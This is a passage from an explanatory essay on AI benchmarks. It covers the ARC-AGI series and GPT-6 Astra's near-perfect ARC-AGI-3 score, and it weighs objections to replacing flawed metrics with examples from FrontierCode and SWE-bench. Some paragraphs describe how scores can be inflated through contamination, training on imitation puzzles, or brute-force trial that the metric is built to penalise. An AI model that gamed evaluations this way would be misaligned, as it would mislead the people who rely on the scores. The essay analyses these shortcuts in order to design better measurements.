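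The design targets the two shortcuts Chollet had described: building in human knowledge and training on enormous amounts of experience. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a program written for one is of little use for the next. Each puzzle gives only a few examples to learn from, and the official test puzzles are secret. People need no special knowledge to solve the puzzles, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

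Contestants still found ways around some of this. The winner of the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest entry had reached 53.5% with a model that trained further on each new puzzle's examples. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

Chollet and colleagues then described a subtler problem, which they call knowledge overfitting. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which color. Yet when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one, it correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It must have learned ARC's color code from ARC material in its training data.

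A model can improve its score on the secret puzzles without memorizing them. Developers can have it generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a secret puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practiced. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened with both versions of ARC, by accident or on purpose, but they could not measure how much it raised the scores.

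The color code proves that the model was trained on ARC material, which is not surprising for a public dataset that people have discussed online since 2019. It is weak evidence that the high scores come from practice. Researchers could test this by changing the format, for example by using hexagonal cells or an unfamiliar color code, and checking whether models' scores drop while people's stay the same.

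### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, changed the task to small games that a player has to explore without instructions, working out both the rules and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) launched the benchmark in March and reported that people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored 0.26%.

Its scoring is stricter than a count of solved games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a level as roughly

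(h / a)²

where h is the number of moves a fairly efficient person needs and a is the number the AI system uses. Twice as many moves as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%. This discourages a system from trying everything until something works, a shortcut that would do well if only the final result counted. Later levels also carry more weight, because luck is more likely to help on the first one.

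At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. No model with a score that low could have been playing well, but the scores may slightly understate what the models could do. In a five-level game, the first level is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A model that solved the first level of every game, but took five times as many moves as a person, would score only 0.27%.

The foundation also tested how much a *harness* could help. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and it can include tools and advice. Researchers built harnesses for three of the public games, and the foundation tried them on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

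The foundation concluded that a harness's performance on games its designers know doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its example is less clear, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with. The harness evidently carried over very well to one new game and not at all to the other. That is still a good reason to distrust an average score, and the official ranking excluded harnesses designed for the benchmark.

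Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best results under two setups, both on games hidden from the public.

| Setup | What the model could keep between moves | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chose to write down | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when it got too long | 99.9% | $18,817 |

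The second setup uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations and contains no advice about the games. With the model on its "low" reasoning setting, the score rose from 17.5% under the first setup to 98.0% under the second. The first setup measures both how well a model takes notes and how well it learns a game. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also do badly.

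The metric leaves out computing cost, because a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while people in ARC Prize's study received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. But cost fell as the score rose. The second setup was cheaper at every reasoning setting and used about half as many tokens on the games that both setups solved. This is the opposite of what the shortcut rule predicts for a quality the metric omits.

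### Can a benchmark lead to general ability?

Chollet argued that once researchers fix a task, they will always find a narrow program for it before they find general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, fits that argument well. GPT-6 Astra does not fit it, because it is a general-purpose model that also came second on FrontierCode 2.0 and had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4 among the models Cognition compared. Its ARC score is therefore hard to explain as the work of a program that can only play ARC's games.

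Chollet could reply that ARC-AGI-3 isn't a fixed task in his sense, because every game has different rules and the score depends on how quickly a system learns them, which is close to his definition of intelligence. If so, the result supports another part of his view, that people get what they measure. Researchers who measured chess got a chess machine. Astra, which solved ARC-AGI-3, learns quickly, and it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

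There is some doubt about how it learned to do this. The foundation had warned that developers could train a model on large numbers of imitation games. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but not from practicing on imitations. The foundation tried to limit the value of such practice by making the secret games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

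ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The games have clear goals and always respond to a move in the same way, which is rarely true of work outside a game. The organizers had said at launch that a top score would not prove general intelligence, but they had also wrongly expected people to keep an advantage in the number of moves needed.

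No single benchmark can settle the disagreement. If every test that AI passes turns out to have been too narrow, no result could count against Chollet's claim. He offered a better criterion in December 2024, writing that general intelligence will have arrived once people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This can be checked only by continuing to make new tests.

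### Two objections to changing metrics

One objection to adding metrics is that it makes a team's direction less clear, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a team has 100 candidates and rejects only those that another candidate beats on every quality it measures. If the qualities are unrelated, the number of candidates left grows quickly as the team measures more of them.

| Qualities measured | Candidates left, on average |
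|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |

With five separate scores, nearly half the candidates can be called the best in some sense, and their supporters will argue for them. Constraint metrics avoid this because the team ranks every candidate that passes by one number, but they also leave fewer candidates to choose from. If four thresholds each exclude half the candidates at random, about six out of 100 remain. The best of six is typically 1.3 standard deviations above average on the main metric, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. The loss is smaller when good qualities tend to go together. In the shop example, the team lost one percentage point of accuracy and got a model it could use.

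FrontierCode shows that even a long list of requirements can produce a single ranking. The maintainers still disagree, but they do so once, when they decide what counts as a blocker, rather than every time someone compares two models.

The other objection is that every repaired metric has omissions of its own, as all the replacements here do. FrontierCode judges code when an agent submits it, so it can't measure how much work the code causes a year later. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves and leaves out the money spent. A replacement is still an improvement if its omissions matter less than the old ones. FrontierCode covers much of what SWE-bench left out, just as Europe's newer emissions test, though flawed, came closer to real driving than the old one. SWE-Bench Pro is discouraging because its tests turned out to be no more reliable than the old ones.

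Regularly replacing a metric may itself protect the qualities it omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimizer does less harm if people keep revising its target, because it never has time to push one incomplete metric to the extreme. But good replacements take a lot of work. The 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took more than 40 hours per task to write, or at least 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. Replacements may also not last long. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 in the year of its release.

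Replacing a metric also means that old and new scores can't be compared directly. Someone who saw Opus 4.8's score rise from 34.3% to 46.5% might have thought the model had improved. Cognition avoided this problem with version 2.0 by scoring the same eight models on both versions. An engineering team can do the same by keeping a few old models and scoring them again whenever it changes the metric.
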